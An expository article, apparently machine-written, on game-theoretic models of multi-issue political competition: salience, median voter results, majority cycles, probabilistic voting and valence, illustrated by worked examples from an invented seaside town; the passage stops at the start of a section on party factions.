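# Political competition over several issues: how parties, voters and uncoordinated partisans choose issues and positions

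## Issues, positions and the people who care about them

Political scientists and game theorists both study political competition over several issues. Parties, voters and activists disagree about more than one question at once, and must decide which questions to spend effort on and what position to take on each. Much of the work builds on two old models. In 1921 the French mathematician Émile Borel described what is now called the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their troops over several battlefields and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling compared political parties to shops choosing a site along a main street, and in 1957 Anthony Downs extended the comparison into a theory of elections.

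### Positions and distances

An issue is a question on which a person can take a position, and modellers draw it as a line. In an invented seaside town, for example, one issue is how late the harbour may work, from 0 (closed at dusk) to 10 (open all night). Another is how much of the old quarter should be car-free, from 0 (none) to 10 (all). A resident's ideal point is the list of positions, one per issue, that she would most like the town to adopt. A platform is the list that a party or candidate offers. With two issues, ideal points and platforms are points on a plane, and each further issue adds a dimension.

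Representing an issue as a line assumes that citizens agree on how the positions are ordered, even if they disagree about which is best. Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, singles out this assumption, known as single-peaked preferences. Under it, anyone whose favourite position is 2 prefers 4 to 6, and a candidate standing between two others is never anybody's last choice. Some issues have no natural order, such as which of three villages should get a ferry, and a modeller who put the villages on a line would be inventing one.

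Salience is the weight an issue carries when a person compares platforms. The cost of platform x to a person with ideal point t is then a weighted sum of gaps:

cost = Σₖ wₖ |xₖ − tₖ|

Here k runs over the issues, wₖ is the salience of issue k to that person, and the bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. She prefers the platform with the smaller weighted distance. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling them all doubles every distance and changes no ranking. *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria* (Humphreys and Laver, 2009) uses the established name "city block" for these preferences, because the distances on each issue add up like a walk through a grid of streets.

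Suppose a resident's ideal point is (2, 8), meaning she wants an early harbour and a mostly car-free old quarter. Party P offers (3, 4) and party Q offers (7, 8). P is 1 away from her on the harbour and 4 away on cars. Q is 5 away on the harbour and matches her ideal on cars.

| Weight on harbour | Weight on cars | Cost of P | Cost of Q | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie |
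| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | P |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Q |

The parties' positions and the resident's views on the harbour and cars are the same in every row. A campaign that gets her thinking about cars can therefore win her for Q without changing Q's platform. It could not win her for a third party at (5, 3), which is further from her than P on both issues and so loses to P whatever weights she gives them.

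*Thinking About Salience* (Humphreys and Garry 2000) gives a similar example with three options and two issues, in which each option in turn becomes a voter's favorite as the weights on the issues change. Across a whole electorate, a candidate may first gain votes and then lose them as an issue grows in importance. Each voter changes sides at most once, but different voters switch at different weights and in opposite directions.

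They also point out that political scientists use the word salience for several things. The meaning above, which they call the classical one, is a weight that doesn't depend on the person's ideal point. On some questions the two can't be separated. If everybody would like more money for both schools and roads, and the budget is fixed, then caring more about schools is the same as wanting a larger share for schools. Others use salience to mean willingness to trade, or how much a person would give up on one issue to gain a little on another, which depends on both her ideal point and her weights. A survey that asks people how important an issue is may be measuring any of these.

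The rule's use of a plain sum of gaps is also contestable. Humphreys and Garry square the gaps before weighting them, as is usual in the older literature. With equal weights, this ranks platforms by straight-line (Euclidean) distance. In the example, squaring with equal weights gives P a weighted total of 8.5 and Q a total of 12.5, so the resident votes for P instead of being indifferent. She becomes indifferent only when the weight on the harbour falls to 0.4, where both totals are 10. Under the plain sum, she would vote for Q at that weight. The results differ because squaring penalises one large gap more than several small ones with the same sum, and Q has the largest gap.

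The few direct tests that Humphreys and Laver found mostly favour the plain sum over Euclidean distance as a description of real people's preferences, though they call the matter an open question. The tests include one on how warmly Norwegian survey respondents felt towards their parties and one on attitudes to American presidential candidates. Zeitlin and Coupette (2026), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, cite a growing body of work in which Euclidean distance in a few dimensions fits preferences badly, including in politics. They also prove that, given enough dimensions, a modeller can reproduce any rankings by placing voters and alternatives in space, using either kind of distance. With five candidates, four dimensions are always enough, however many voters there are. A good fit in many dimensions is therefore weak evidence that voters compare distances.

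Finally, the sum treats the issues as separate, so what a person wants on one does not depend on what happens on another. It cannot represent a resident who would accept a night harbour provided lorries kept out of the old quarter. Humphreys and Garry note that when preferences are linked in this way, even three people with the same ideal point can produce a majority cycle, in which one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and another prefers z to x.

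### Games and equilibrium

A voter choosing between two platforms only has to compare distances. A party's choice is harder because its best platform or campaign issue depends on what its rival does. Game theory is the study of such situations. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the complete lists of everyone's actions. A best response is an action that does at least as well for a player as any other, given the others' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can do better by changing only her own action. It is a pure equilibrium if every player settles on one definite action.

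Osborne suggests an example that suits the town. Two officials of the same party, Ada and Ben, must each tell the newspapers where the party stands on the harbour. Ada wants the party to support late hours and Ben wants it to support early ones, but both think contradicting each other would be worse than agreeing on either position. Ada's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben says late | Ben says early |
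|---|---|---|
| **Ada says late** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ada says early** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Ada's best response is to say whatever Ben says. If he says late, for example, she gets 2 by saying late and 0 by saying early. The same holds for Ben, so the game has two pure equilibria, one where both say early and one where both say late. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one they will play.

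Other games have no pure equilibrium. Suppose the mayor's party and its challenger each pick one issue, harbour or cars, for the last week of the campaign. The mayor's party gains if both pick the same issue, and the challenger gains if they differ. Whatever they pick, one side would have done better by switching. This is the game of Matching Pennies, which Osborne (2004) works through in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*. Its equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the challenger picks each issue half the time, the mayor's party matches it half the time whatever it does, so it has no reason to stop picking each issue half the time itself. The other side could exploit any other probability. If the challenger picked cars with probability 0.6, the mayor's party would do best to campaign on cars every time, and the challenger would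 then want to campaign only on the harbour. Osborne adds that nobody has to choose at random, because the same equilibrium describes a population in which half the people always choose one action and half always choose the other. This is the more natural interpretation for a crowd of volunteers.

Nash equilibrium considers only one player changing their action at a time. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, note that it ignores the instability that may arise when several players act together. Suppose the majority on each issue gets its way, and one side has three more people than the other on the harbour issue. If one opponent moves there from another issue, the outcome stays the same, but if four move together, their side wins. An arrangement can therefore be an equilibrium only because the people who could upset it have no way to agree to do so.

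The concept also requires players to have correct expectations of one another. Osborne justifies this by assuming that players have long experience against ever-changing opponents. That describes buyers and sellers in a market better than two parties that have competed with each other for decades. And people do not always play the equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game in which two players each name a sum between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower sum, and whoever named more pays the other $5. Each player does best by naming a dollar less than the other whenever the rules allow it, so the only equilibrium is for both to name $180. Of some 21,000 students of game theory who answered the question, 22% named $180 and 43% named $300. Osborne and Rubinstein think it possible that many of them cared about more than the money, in which case the dollar amounts did not fully represent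 their preferences and they were playing a different game.

### Who is choosing

Anyone who enters this kind of competition chooses which issue to spend money, time, words or votes on, and what position to take on it. These two choices are easy to confuse. Party P, for instance, can keep its platform at (3, 4) and spend its whole budget on the harbour issue, where it is closer than Q to the resident at (2, 8).

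Those choices depend on who makes them. The simplest models treat a party as a single player with a single aim. Gehlbach, in *Electoral Competition under Certainty*, describes two versions. In one, which descends from Hotelling and Downs, a party cares only about its chance of winning. In the other, which Donald Wittman proposed in 1973, a party cares about the policy that results and wants office for that reason. Gehlbach notes that modellers generally give all the parties in a model the same kind of aim.

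Many parties contain both people who mainly want to win and people who mainly care about policy. Imagine that one wing of party Q would accept any platform that wins the town hall, while another would rather lose than give up the car-free quarter. A move from (7, 8) to (7, 5) might please the first wing and appal the second. The party then has no single ranking of platforms, so it is unclear what would count as its best response. A model of such a party needs a rule for how its factions reach a decision.

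Some people want the same thing but have nobody to direct them. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023) model this case in *Private Blotto*, named for private soldiers who choose for themselves, without the colonel of Borel's game. Each agent puts one unit of effort into one issue but cares about the result on all of them. Their leading example is social media users who add corrective notes to posts, but they think the game may suit political contests even better than Borel's does, since donors and activist groups with a common goal often cannot coordinate, for practical or legal reasons.

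In such a game, an outcome rule combines the positions of the agents working on each issue into one number, which is the result on that issue, and no one chooses a platform. If two people at 0 and one at 10 work on the harbour question, the median is 0 and the mean is about 3.3. An agent's cost is the same sum of distances as before, with equal weights and with the results in place of a party's promises, plus a fixed penalty for every issue that nobody works on. Donahue and Kleinberg call an arrangement of agents over issues stable when no single agent can lower her cost by moving to another issue, which makes it a pure Nash equilibrium.

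They also assume that the agents are polarised: everyone belongs to one of two groups, each united within itself and opposed to the other on every issue in play. In the town this would mean that all who want a late harbour also want cars in the old quarter, and all who want an early harbour want the cars out. One resident in favour of both late hours and a car-free quarter is enough to break the pattern. (Gehlbach uses "polarized" in a narrower sense, for two parties whose ideal points lie on opposite sides of the median voter's.)

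The assumption makes the mathematics tractable because a person's allies on one issue are her allies on all of them. Many electorates and parliaments are not divided this way, and Donahue and Kleinberg name a wider range of opinions as a natural extension. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) examines South Korea's National Assembly, where two standard methods of placing legislators on one left–right line from their recorded votes gave inconsistent positions for two of the parties in the 17th Assembly. The paper attributes the inconsistency to conflict along several dimensions at once. When conflict has several dimensions, members who vote together on one bill may well oppose each other on the next, and a model with two solid blocs would put many of them on the wrong side.

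## Choosing a position on one issue and on several

### One issue and two parties

Suppose the harbour is the town's only issue and five residents have ideal points at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. Each votes for the nearer of two parties, and each party wants only to win. If P stands at 3 and Q at 7, the halfway point is 5, so P gets the residents at 1, 2 and 4 and wins. If Q moves to 4, Q wins, because only the residents at 1 and 2 are then nearer to P. P's best response is to move to 4 as well and tie. Neither party can now gain by moving, because a party that moves away from 4 gets at most two votes and loses.

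The argument is general. A losing party can always copy its rival and tie, so in equilibrium neither party loses. If they tie anywhere other than at the median, the position with as many voters on one side as on the other, either can win by moving there. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to stand at the median, which is the median voter theorem as it applies to parties. In 1948 Duncan Black proved the corresponding result for committees, that with single-peaked preferences the median member's favourite position beats any other in a majority vote. Only the number of voters on each side matters, so if the resident at 9 came to want the harbour open all night, the mean ideal point would rise but both parties would stay at 4.

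Osborne's 1995 survey goes through the premises one at a time, and several turn out to matter little. The parties reach the median whether they announce their positions together, in a fixed order or whenever they like. They also reach it if they care about policy instead of office, provided that they know where the median is and want to pull policy in opposite directions from it. (Parties that are unsure where the median lies, or whose members disagree with one another, can end up apart.)

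With three parties, it is no longer an equilibrium for all of them to choose the median. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and three parties stand at 5, each gets a third of the vote. A party that moves to 5.1 gets everyone above 5.05, or 49.5% of the vote, and leaves the others with about 25% each. Osborne considers a game with three or more candidates who would rather stay out than lose, but would rather tie for first place with one rival than stay out. For almost any distribution of voters' ideal points, this game has no pure equilibrium. He also describes a model in which strategic voters make the median an equilibrium again. If a candidate moves away from it, everyone who prefers the median to the new position votes for the same candidate at the median. That model assumes that voting costs nothing and that everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

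Parties' positions also depend on whether everybody votes. A party that moves towards its rival wins people in the middle, but some supporters on its far side may no longer find it worthwhile to vote. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026) proves that this loss alone can keep parties apart. If voting costs are uniformly distributed and the electorate is symmetric and not too uneven, the parties can be in equilibrium at the quartiles. For voters spread evenly from 0 to 10, these are 2.5 and 7.5. In 1995 Osborne knew of no example of such an equilibrium in a related model, where voters also weigh the chance that their vote will change the result.

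### A second issue

With two issues, the natural guess is that both parties should take the median on each. Three residents are enough to show that this can fail. Their ideal points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), and each prefers the platform at the shorter straight-line distance. The median is 2 on the first issue and 0 on the second. These are the distances to (2, 0) and to two other platforms:

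| Platform | From (0, 0) | From (4, 0) | From (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| (2.5, 1.8) | 3.08 | 2.34 | 1.30 |

The residents at (0, 0) and (2, 3) prefer (1.5, 0.5) to (2, 0), so (1.5, 0.5) wins 2–1. The residents at (4, 0) and (2, 3) prefer (2.5, 1.8) to (1.5, 0.5), so (2.5, 1.8) wins 2–1. But the residents at (0, 0) and (4, 0) prefer (2, 0) to (2.5, 1.8), so majority voting returns to (2, 0).

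Every other platform can also be beaten. Moving a platform straight towards a side of the triangle brings it closer to both residents at the ends of that side. The three sides have no point in common, so every platform is off at least one side and loses to some platform nearer that side. Two parties that want only to win therefore have no pure equilibrium, because each can beat whatever the other offers.

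In 1967 Charles Plott worked out the restrictive conditions under which an electorate has an unbeaten platform. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates and extends his result. Suppose there is an odd number of voters with smooth (differentiable) preferences, and a platform x is the ideal point of at most one of them. Then x is a local equilibrium, meaning that no nearby platform beats it, if and only if all the voters not at x can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move policy in exactly opposite directions. If voters prefer platforms closer to their ideal points in straight-line distance, x must lie on the line between the two ideal points in every pair, and no distant platform beats it either.

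In the example, the residents at (0, 0) and (4, 0) form a pair around (2, 0), but the resident at (2, 3) has no partner. If two more people moved to town, with ideal points (2, −1) and (2, 0), then (2, 0) would be unbeatable. It would be beatable if the first newcomer wanted (2.1, −1) instead. McKelvey and colleagues show that a continuous electorate needs the same symmetry for a point x to be unbeatable, and they expect this to be rare. For every cone of directions from x, the share of voters who want to move policy into that cone must equal the share who want to move it into the opposite one. The symmetry is not necessary when several voters share the ideal point x. If both newcomers were at (2, 0), for instance, no more than two of the five residents would ever vote to leave it, though the resident at (2, 3) would still have no partner.

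The instability also depends on how people measure distance. If the three residents add up the gaps on the two issues with equal weights, as in the cost formula introduced earlier, (2, 0) beats every other platform. It lies on a shortest route along the grid between any two residents, so no platform can be closer to both. Humphreys and Laver worked out when an issue-by-issue median is unbeaten in this way with more voters and more issues. But (2, 0) can still lose if the residents weigh the issues differently from one another. For example, if the resident at (2, 3) gives the second issue twice the weight of the first, while the others weigh them equally, she and the resident at (0, 0) both prefer (1.25, 0.5) to (2, 0).

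Suppose that a party offers "no" on each of several yes/no questions, and that most voters want "no" on each one. According to *Equilibria in a Hypercube Spatial Voting Model* (2024), this platform is guaranteed to be an equilibrium if the majority on each of d issues is at least 3/4 − 1/(4d). The threshold is one half for one issue and two thirds for three, and it approaches three quarters as the number of issues grows. For an odd number of issues, no lower threshold would guarantee an equilibrium, because some electorates with smaller majorities have none.

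A platform that takes the majority position on every issue can still lose. In an example with five voters and three issues, two voters want "no" on everything, and each of the other three wants "yes" on a different pair of issues. "No" then has a 3–2 majority on every issue. But each of those three voters agrees with an all-"yes" platform on two of the three issues, so that platform beats the all-"no" platform 3–2.

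### How far a majority can be led

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that cycles like the one above can extend to any platform. Suppose there are at least two issues, each voter prefers the platform closer to their ideal point in straight-line distance, and every platform loses to some other. Then for any two platforms x and y, a finite sequence of platforms leads from x to y, and each beats the one before it in a majority vote. Norman Schofield proved a version for differentiable preferences in 1978, and Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of Schofield's proofs. Together, these results are known as the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem.

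McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumed only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. He showed that virtually every platform belongs to the same cycle unless the edge of the set of cycling platforms meets extremely restrictive conditions. The second assumption excludes voters who add up gaps with equal weights, because two such voters who want to move policy the same way on each issue will accept exactly the same small trades between issues.

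The list can even end at a platform that everyone likes less than the first one. In this example, which starts from (2, 0), each platform beats the one above it 2–1:

| Platform | From (0, 0) | From (4, 0) | From (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (−0.7, 1.8) | 1.93 | 5.03 | 2.95 |
| (4, 5) | 6.40 | 5.00 | 2.83 |
| (4, −4.9) | 6.33 | 4.90 | 8.15 |

After three votes, all three residents are at least twice as far from the town's policy as they were at the start.

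The theorem proves that such lists exist, but not that any town, party or parliament will follow one. For a list to work, whoever writes it must know every voter's preferences, and voters must act on differences as small as that between 5.03 and 5.00. Voters must also choose whichever of the two platforms they prefer without considering later votes. If they looked ahead, the resident at (2, 3) might see where (4, 5) leads and join the resident at (0, 0) in voting against it.

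*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) examines what a chairman who writes the agenda can achieve under ordinary rules. If the existing policy must be voted on last, as in normal parliamentary procedure in English-speaking countries, the final winner must be a platform that beats it directly. That rules out (4, −4.9), which loses to (2, 0) 3–0.

Even without such rules, moving policy a long way takes many votes. Feld and colleagues calculate a minimum number using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. When an unbeaten platform exists, every median line passes through it and the yolk shrinks to that point. For the three residents, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, with its centre at (2, 1.07) and a radius of 1.07.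 One majority vote can move policy away from the centre by at most twice the radius, so it would take at least nine votes to get from (2, 0) to a platform 20 units from the centre.

The voters would also have to accept large swings from side to side, because a policy far from the centre loses mostly to policies nearer the centre or on the opposite side of it. Feld and colleagues calculate what happens when the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may differ from the current policy by more than 6 units. One vote can move a policy that is 2 units from the centre another 2 units out, but it can move a policy at 10 units out by at most 0.58 more, and one at 30 units by at most 0.2. Moving inwards is easier, since an agenda of at most two votes can reach any platform nearer the centre than the current one.

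These results apply when there are two issues, voters judge positions by straight-line distance from their ideal points, and the number of voters is odd, with no two sharing an ideal point. The smaller the yolk, the more reassuring the results are. Feld and colleagues expect it to be small relative to the spread of opinion in most electorates, but it is large in the three-voter example.

### Platforms that competing parties would avoid

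The agenda results concern one person who controls what comes to a vote. When two parties compete, each has a reason to avoid some platforms. Platform x covers platform y if x beats y, beats everything that y beats, and at least ties everything that y ties. A party offering y could then switch to x and never do worse, whatever its rival offers. The uncovered set consists of the platforms that no other platform covers. McKelvey showed in 1986 that several forms of competition lead to outcomes inside it.

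The uncovered set lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. For the three residents this distance is 4.28, so the bound includes the whole triangle and a large area outside it. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. For any platform outside the triangle, the nearest point on the triangle's edge is closer to all three residents, so they all prefer it. If everyone prefers one platform to another, the first covers the second. Parties that avoid covered platforms would therefore stay inside the triangle, though the argument does not determine where.

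The parties could also randomise. Osborne cites a proof by Gerald Kramer that a mixed equilibrium exists if the distribution of preferences is continuous, each voter's preferences are suitably convex, and both candidates maximise the same continuous function of their margin. At least one such equilibrium uses only platforms in a central region around the points where median lines cross. Randomising is less convincing as a description of how parties choose platforms than of the last-week campaign choice in Matching Pennies. A platform is public and usually stands for months, so whichever one a party draws, its rival can see it and would like to revise its own. The equilibrium applies if both parties must commit before they see each other's choice.

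Requiring a larger majority for change also brings stability. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no proposal can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite outcome, however many issues there are. Three isolated residents do not meet those conditions. The mean of their ideal points is (2, 1), but two thirds of them, more than 64%, prefer (2, 0.9).

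### Uncertain voters and the mean

In all these models, a voter who is even slightly nearer to one party is certain to vote for it, so a small move by a party can swing a whole bloc of votes. In probabilistic voting models, a party that moves slightly closer to a voter becomes only slightly more likely to get her vote, perhaps because the party does not know everything that influences her.

In a simple version, one party offers x and the other offers y. Voter i has ideal point tᵢ, and she votes for the first party with probability

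pᵢ = 1/2 + bᵢ(|y − tᵢ|² − |x − tᵢ|²)

where the bars mean straight-line distance and bᵢ measures how strongly she responds to differences between the platforms. The bᵢ must be small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. Adding up over n voters gives the first party's expected vote:

n/2 + Σᵢ bᵢ|y − tᵢ|² − Σᵢ bᵢ|x − tᵢ|²

The first party controls only x, so it should make the last sum as small as possible, whatever y is. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σᵢ bᵢ(x − tᵢ) = 0, and hence

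x = Σᵢ bᵢtᵢ / Σᵢ bᵢ

This point is the mean of the ideal points, weighted by responsiveness. The second party faces the same problem and chooses the same point, so the game has a single pure equilibrium with any number of issues. If the three residents are equally responsive, the equilibrium is (2, 1). If the resident at (2, 3) is twice as responsive as the others, it is (2, 1.5). The cycle disappears because each platform now has a single total, and ranking platforms by their totals cannot produce a cycle.

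The mean comes from squaring the distances. If voters instead respond to the plain sum of the distances, the same steps lead to a weighted median on each issue, which for the three equally responsive residents is again (2, 0). Squaring also makes a person with extreme views more sensitive than a moderate to the difference between two moderate platforms. Osborne is uncomfortable with that implication and knows of no convincing evidence for or against it.

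Another objection is that the formula for pᵢ assumes how voters behave without explaining why. John Ledyard's model from the 1980s offers an explanation, in which people vote only if the expected benefit exceeds their private cost of voting. Both candidates then choose the platform that maximises the population's expected utility, which is again the mean when losses are squared. But because their platforms are identical, voting has no expected benefit and nobody votes.

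The simple version also assumes that responsiveness stays constant. In most models the probability follows an S-shaped curve, and some parties have an advantage that has nothing to do with policy, such as a leader whom people trust. Political scientists call this advantage valence. Schofield (2007), in *The Mean Voter Theorem*, asked when parties will still converge on the mean in that case. Let β be the weight voters give to squared distance, v² the variance of ideal points summed over the issues, and ρ the expected vote share of the party with the lowest valence when every party stands at the mean. His convergence coefficient is

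c = 2β(1 − 2ρ)v²

To see where it comes from, suppose the weakest party moves slightly away from the mean on one issue, where the variance of ideal points is σ². With the usual logistic curve, the second derivative of its expected vote share has the same sign as 2β(1 − 2ρ)σ² − 1. The −1 is the loss from moving away from the average voter. The other term arises because the logistic curve bends upwards below one half, so a party that most people are unlikely to vote for gains more among the voters it approaches than it loses among those it leaves, many of whom it had little chance of winning anyway.

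For the mean to be a local equilibrium, the term 2β(1 − 2ρ)σ² must not exceed 1 on any issue. Summing over w issues shows that c must not exceed w (Schofield and Ozdemir 2008). If c is below 1, the mean is always a local equilibrium, because the variance in any one direction cannot exceed the total. If c is between 1 and w, whether the mean is a local equilibrium depends on how the variance is divided among the issues. Two equally strong parties have ρ = 1/2 and c = 0, so neither gains from a small move.

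In the example, the variances on the two issues are 8/3 and 2. If β = 0.5 and a party expects 20% of the vote when all parties stand at (2, 1), then c is 2.8. This is more than 2, so the party should leave that position. If it moves to (3.5, 1) while the others stay put, its expected share rises to about 23%, and almost all of that share comes from the resident at (4, 0).

Schofield concluded that when the condition fails, low-valence parties have to adopt positions far from the centre. Real parties do seem to stay apart. Gallego and Schofield (2016), in *Do parties converge to the electoral mean in all political systems?*, report no consistent evidence of convergence to the mean across political systems. Other models also predict this, so it does not show that valence is the cause. Costly voting, for example, keeps parties apart without valence. Bonomi (2024), in *Divide and Diverge*, gets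 divergence in a probabilistic model with two identical parties. Swings in popularity affect the whole electorate at once, and each party values additional power less the more it already has. Distinct platforms insure the parties against these swings, because each keeps a loyal base in a bad year. De Donder and Gallego (2017), in their survey *Electoral Competition and Party Positioning*, stress that results depend on where the uncertainty about elections comes from and what the parties want.

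The derivation above modeled voters' preferences with squared distance, so each extra unit of distance hurts a voter more than the last. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) relaxes this kind of assumption, called concavity, and finds that a probabilistic model can then have several equilibria.

### Computing a good position

These theorems describe equilibria, but a party's strategists may only want the best position against the platforms their rivals have already announced. Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov (2025), in *Optimal Candidate Positioning in Multi-Issue Elections*, study how hard that position is to compute. Around each voter they draw a ball that reaches to the nearest existing candidate. A newcomer wins the voter by taking a position inside the ball, so the best position is a point that lies in as many balls as possible.

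Against a single rival, all the balls meet at the rival's position. Cleveland and colleagues prove that the newcomer can always do best by standing very close to the rival, so it only has to choose a direction. With a rival at (2, 0), a small step up and to the left wins the residents at (0, 0) and (2, 3), which is how (1.5, 0.5) beat (2, 0) above.

With many issues, finding the best direction is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, even if every voter's position on every issue is either −1 or +1. For a fixed number of issues d, Cleveland and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows as n^(d+1) for n voters, so each further issue multiplies the time by roughly n. For two issues, they give a much faster method that takes time proportional to n log n. A crude rule is to pick any direction and its opposite, and take whichever wins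 more voters, which gets at least half of the best possible vote.

Against m rivals, the best position may be far from all of them, and the general method guarantees only 1/m of the most votes a party could win. It is also less clear what a party should maximise, because the position that gets the most votes may not win the election. In one example, candidates stand at 2, 20 and 26 on a single issue, and the nine voters are at 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 22, 22, 24 and 24. A newcomer at 23 gets four votes but loses to the candidate at 2, who gets five. At 1 the newcomer gets only three votes, but takes them all from the candidate at 2, which leaves each rival with two, and wins.

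Cleveland and colleagues assume that the newcomer knows every voter's ideal point and can adopt any position, that rivals stay where they are, and that people vote sincerely. Their results cover straight-line distance and many related measures, but leave open whether similar results hold for the plain sum of gaps across issues. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and the search could be much easier in practice because real opinions on different issues are often correlated.

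Two parties that keep responding to each other's positions may cycle without settling. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in a Two-Party Policy Competition*, analyse a game that always has a pure-strategy equilibrium, however many issues there are. Each party chooses a policy vector of length at most 1. A voter's utility from a policy is its inner product with her preference vector, found by multiplying the two entries for each issue and adding the results. She therefore benefits from a policy that points broadly in the direction of her preferences and is harmed by one that points away from them. The probability that party A wins is 1/2 + (z_A − z_B)·Q/8, where z_A and z_B are the two parties' policies and Q is the sum of all the voters' preference vectors. Each party maximises its own supporters' expected utility, counting what they would get under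 either winner.

Majority cycles cannot arise in this game because a party's chance of winning depends on a single total, as in the simple model above. Lin and colleagues support this assumption with simulated elections on a single issue among 100 voters, with preferences drawn from simple distributions. The party offering more total utility won more often under three rules for how people vote. With two issues, however, a majority can prefer a position that offers less total utility. For example, among the three residents at the corners of the triangle, (2, 0.9) beats the mean 2–1.

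In equilibrium, both parties choose policies of the greatest length allowed, and they compromise only by turning towards Q. With one issue, they cannot compromise this way. If the two groups of supporters lean in opposite directions, the formulas give an equilibrium with one party at −1 and the other at 1, the opposite of what the median voter theorem predicts. This happens because the model uses an inner product to represent preferences, so a resident who wants slightly later harbour hours gains from every extra hour and never reaches an ideal point. That may suit questions on which people mainly want more or less of something, but it poorly describes a resident who wants the harbour to close at ten.

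Whether a pure equilibrium exists also depends on how the chance of winning relates to total utility. In *How Good Is a Two-Party Election Game?* (Lin, Lu and Chen, 2020), each party has a finite list of candidates. When a candidate's chance of winning is her share of the two candidates' combined utility, some games have no pure equilibrium, even if every candidate benefits her own side's supporters more than any opposing candidate would. When candidates meet this condition on supporters' benefits, a pure equilibrium always exists if the chance of winning follows a linear or softmax (S-shaped) formula.

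Finding an equilibrium is easier than proving that one exists. In the newer game, Lin and colleagues let each party repeatedly adjust its policy in whatever direction raised its own payoff. They ran this from 100 random starting points for each of 100 random electorates. Every run settled within 4,000 steps, and about 93% ended at an approximate equilibrium. In the rest, one party could still have gained by switching to another policy. Different starting points sometimes led to different equilibria. Their grid search is guaranteed to find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, but like the method for a single newcomer, it requires complete knowledge of the voters' preferences.

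## Parties whose members cannot be ordered

### Parties that care about policy

Most of the parties so far have been single players whose only aim is to win. Donald Wittman's parties are motivated by policy, but on one issue they too meet at the median if they know where it is, because, as Gehlbach explains, a party can carry out its policy only by winning. Suppose that the median resident wants the harbour at 5, party P's ideal point is 0 and party Q's is 10, and the parties stand at 4 and 6. Each has an even chance of winning, so the expected policy is 5. If P moves to 4.1, it wins for certain and the policy is 4.1, which is closer to its ideal point. Q has the same reason to move closer to the median than P, and neither party stops moving until both reach 5.

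Now suppose the parties know only that the median lies between 4 and 6, with every position equally likely. If P moves from 4 to 4.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5%, but it would enact a policy it likes slightly less. The expected policy rises from 5 to 5.0025, which is slightly worse for P, so P stays at 4 and, by the same reasoning, Q stays at 6. More generally, if the median is equally likely to be anywhere within *a* units of 5, the equilibrium platforms are 5 − *a* and 5 + *a*.

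*Political Competition* (Roemer 2001) shows that parties need both policy motives and uncertainty to stay apart in this way. Under the same uncertainty, two parties that wanted only to win would both go to 5, the position with the best chance. A little uncertainty has little effect, as Randall Calvert pointed out in 1985. If a is 0.1, the platforms are only 0.2 apart. In *Policy Motivation and Party Differences in a Dynamic Spatial Model*, Chappell and Keech (1986) found persistent differences between policy-motivated parties in simulations where it was the voters who lacked information.

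When parties compete on several issues, policy motives help a little to keep platforms stable, even without uncertainty. A party that wants only to win will switch to any platform that beats its rival's, but a policy-motivated party will switch only to one that it also prefers. Suppose the three residents are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), P's ideal point is (1, 6) and Q's is (3, 6). If both parties offer (2, 3), neither can gain by moving. The resident at (2, 3) votes against any change, so a new platform needs the votes of the other two. Every platform that they both prefer to (2, 3) is further from both parties' ideal points.

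This way of avoiding the problem fails when there is a third issue. Duggan's *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium* (2004) reports that equilibria with three or more issues almost always require voters to pair off with others who want to move policy in the opposite direction, much as in Plott's theorem. When an equilibrium exists, the parties' platforms are nearly always identical.

Policy-motivated parties that compete on several issues under uncertainty sometimes have an equilibrium in which their platforms differ. In one of Roemer's examples, the parties choose an income tax rate and how to divide the revenue between two public goods. One party represents people who can earn $20,000 and the other represents people who can earn $50,000. In equilibrium, the first party proposes a tax rate of about 22%, the second proposes about 15%, and the first wins with probability 0.53. The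 equilibrium survives small changes to the example's numbers, but Roemer knows of no interesting conditions that guarantee that one exists.

### A party of factions

Roemer rejects the usual remedies for models that have no equilibrium. He thinks it is unrealistic to assume that parties randomise, since they are public institutions whose preferences are roughly known. He also rejects models in which one party moves first, because parties write their manifestos at about the same time. In his view, if real parties settle on platforms but a model has no equilibrium, the model's description of parties is probably wrong.

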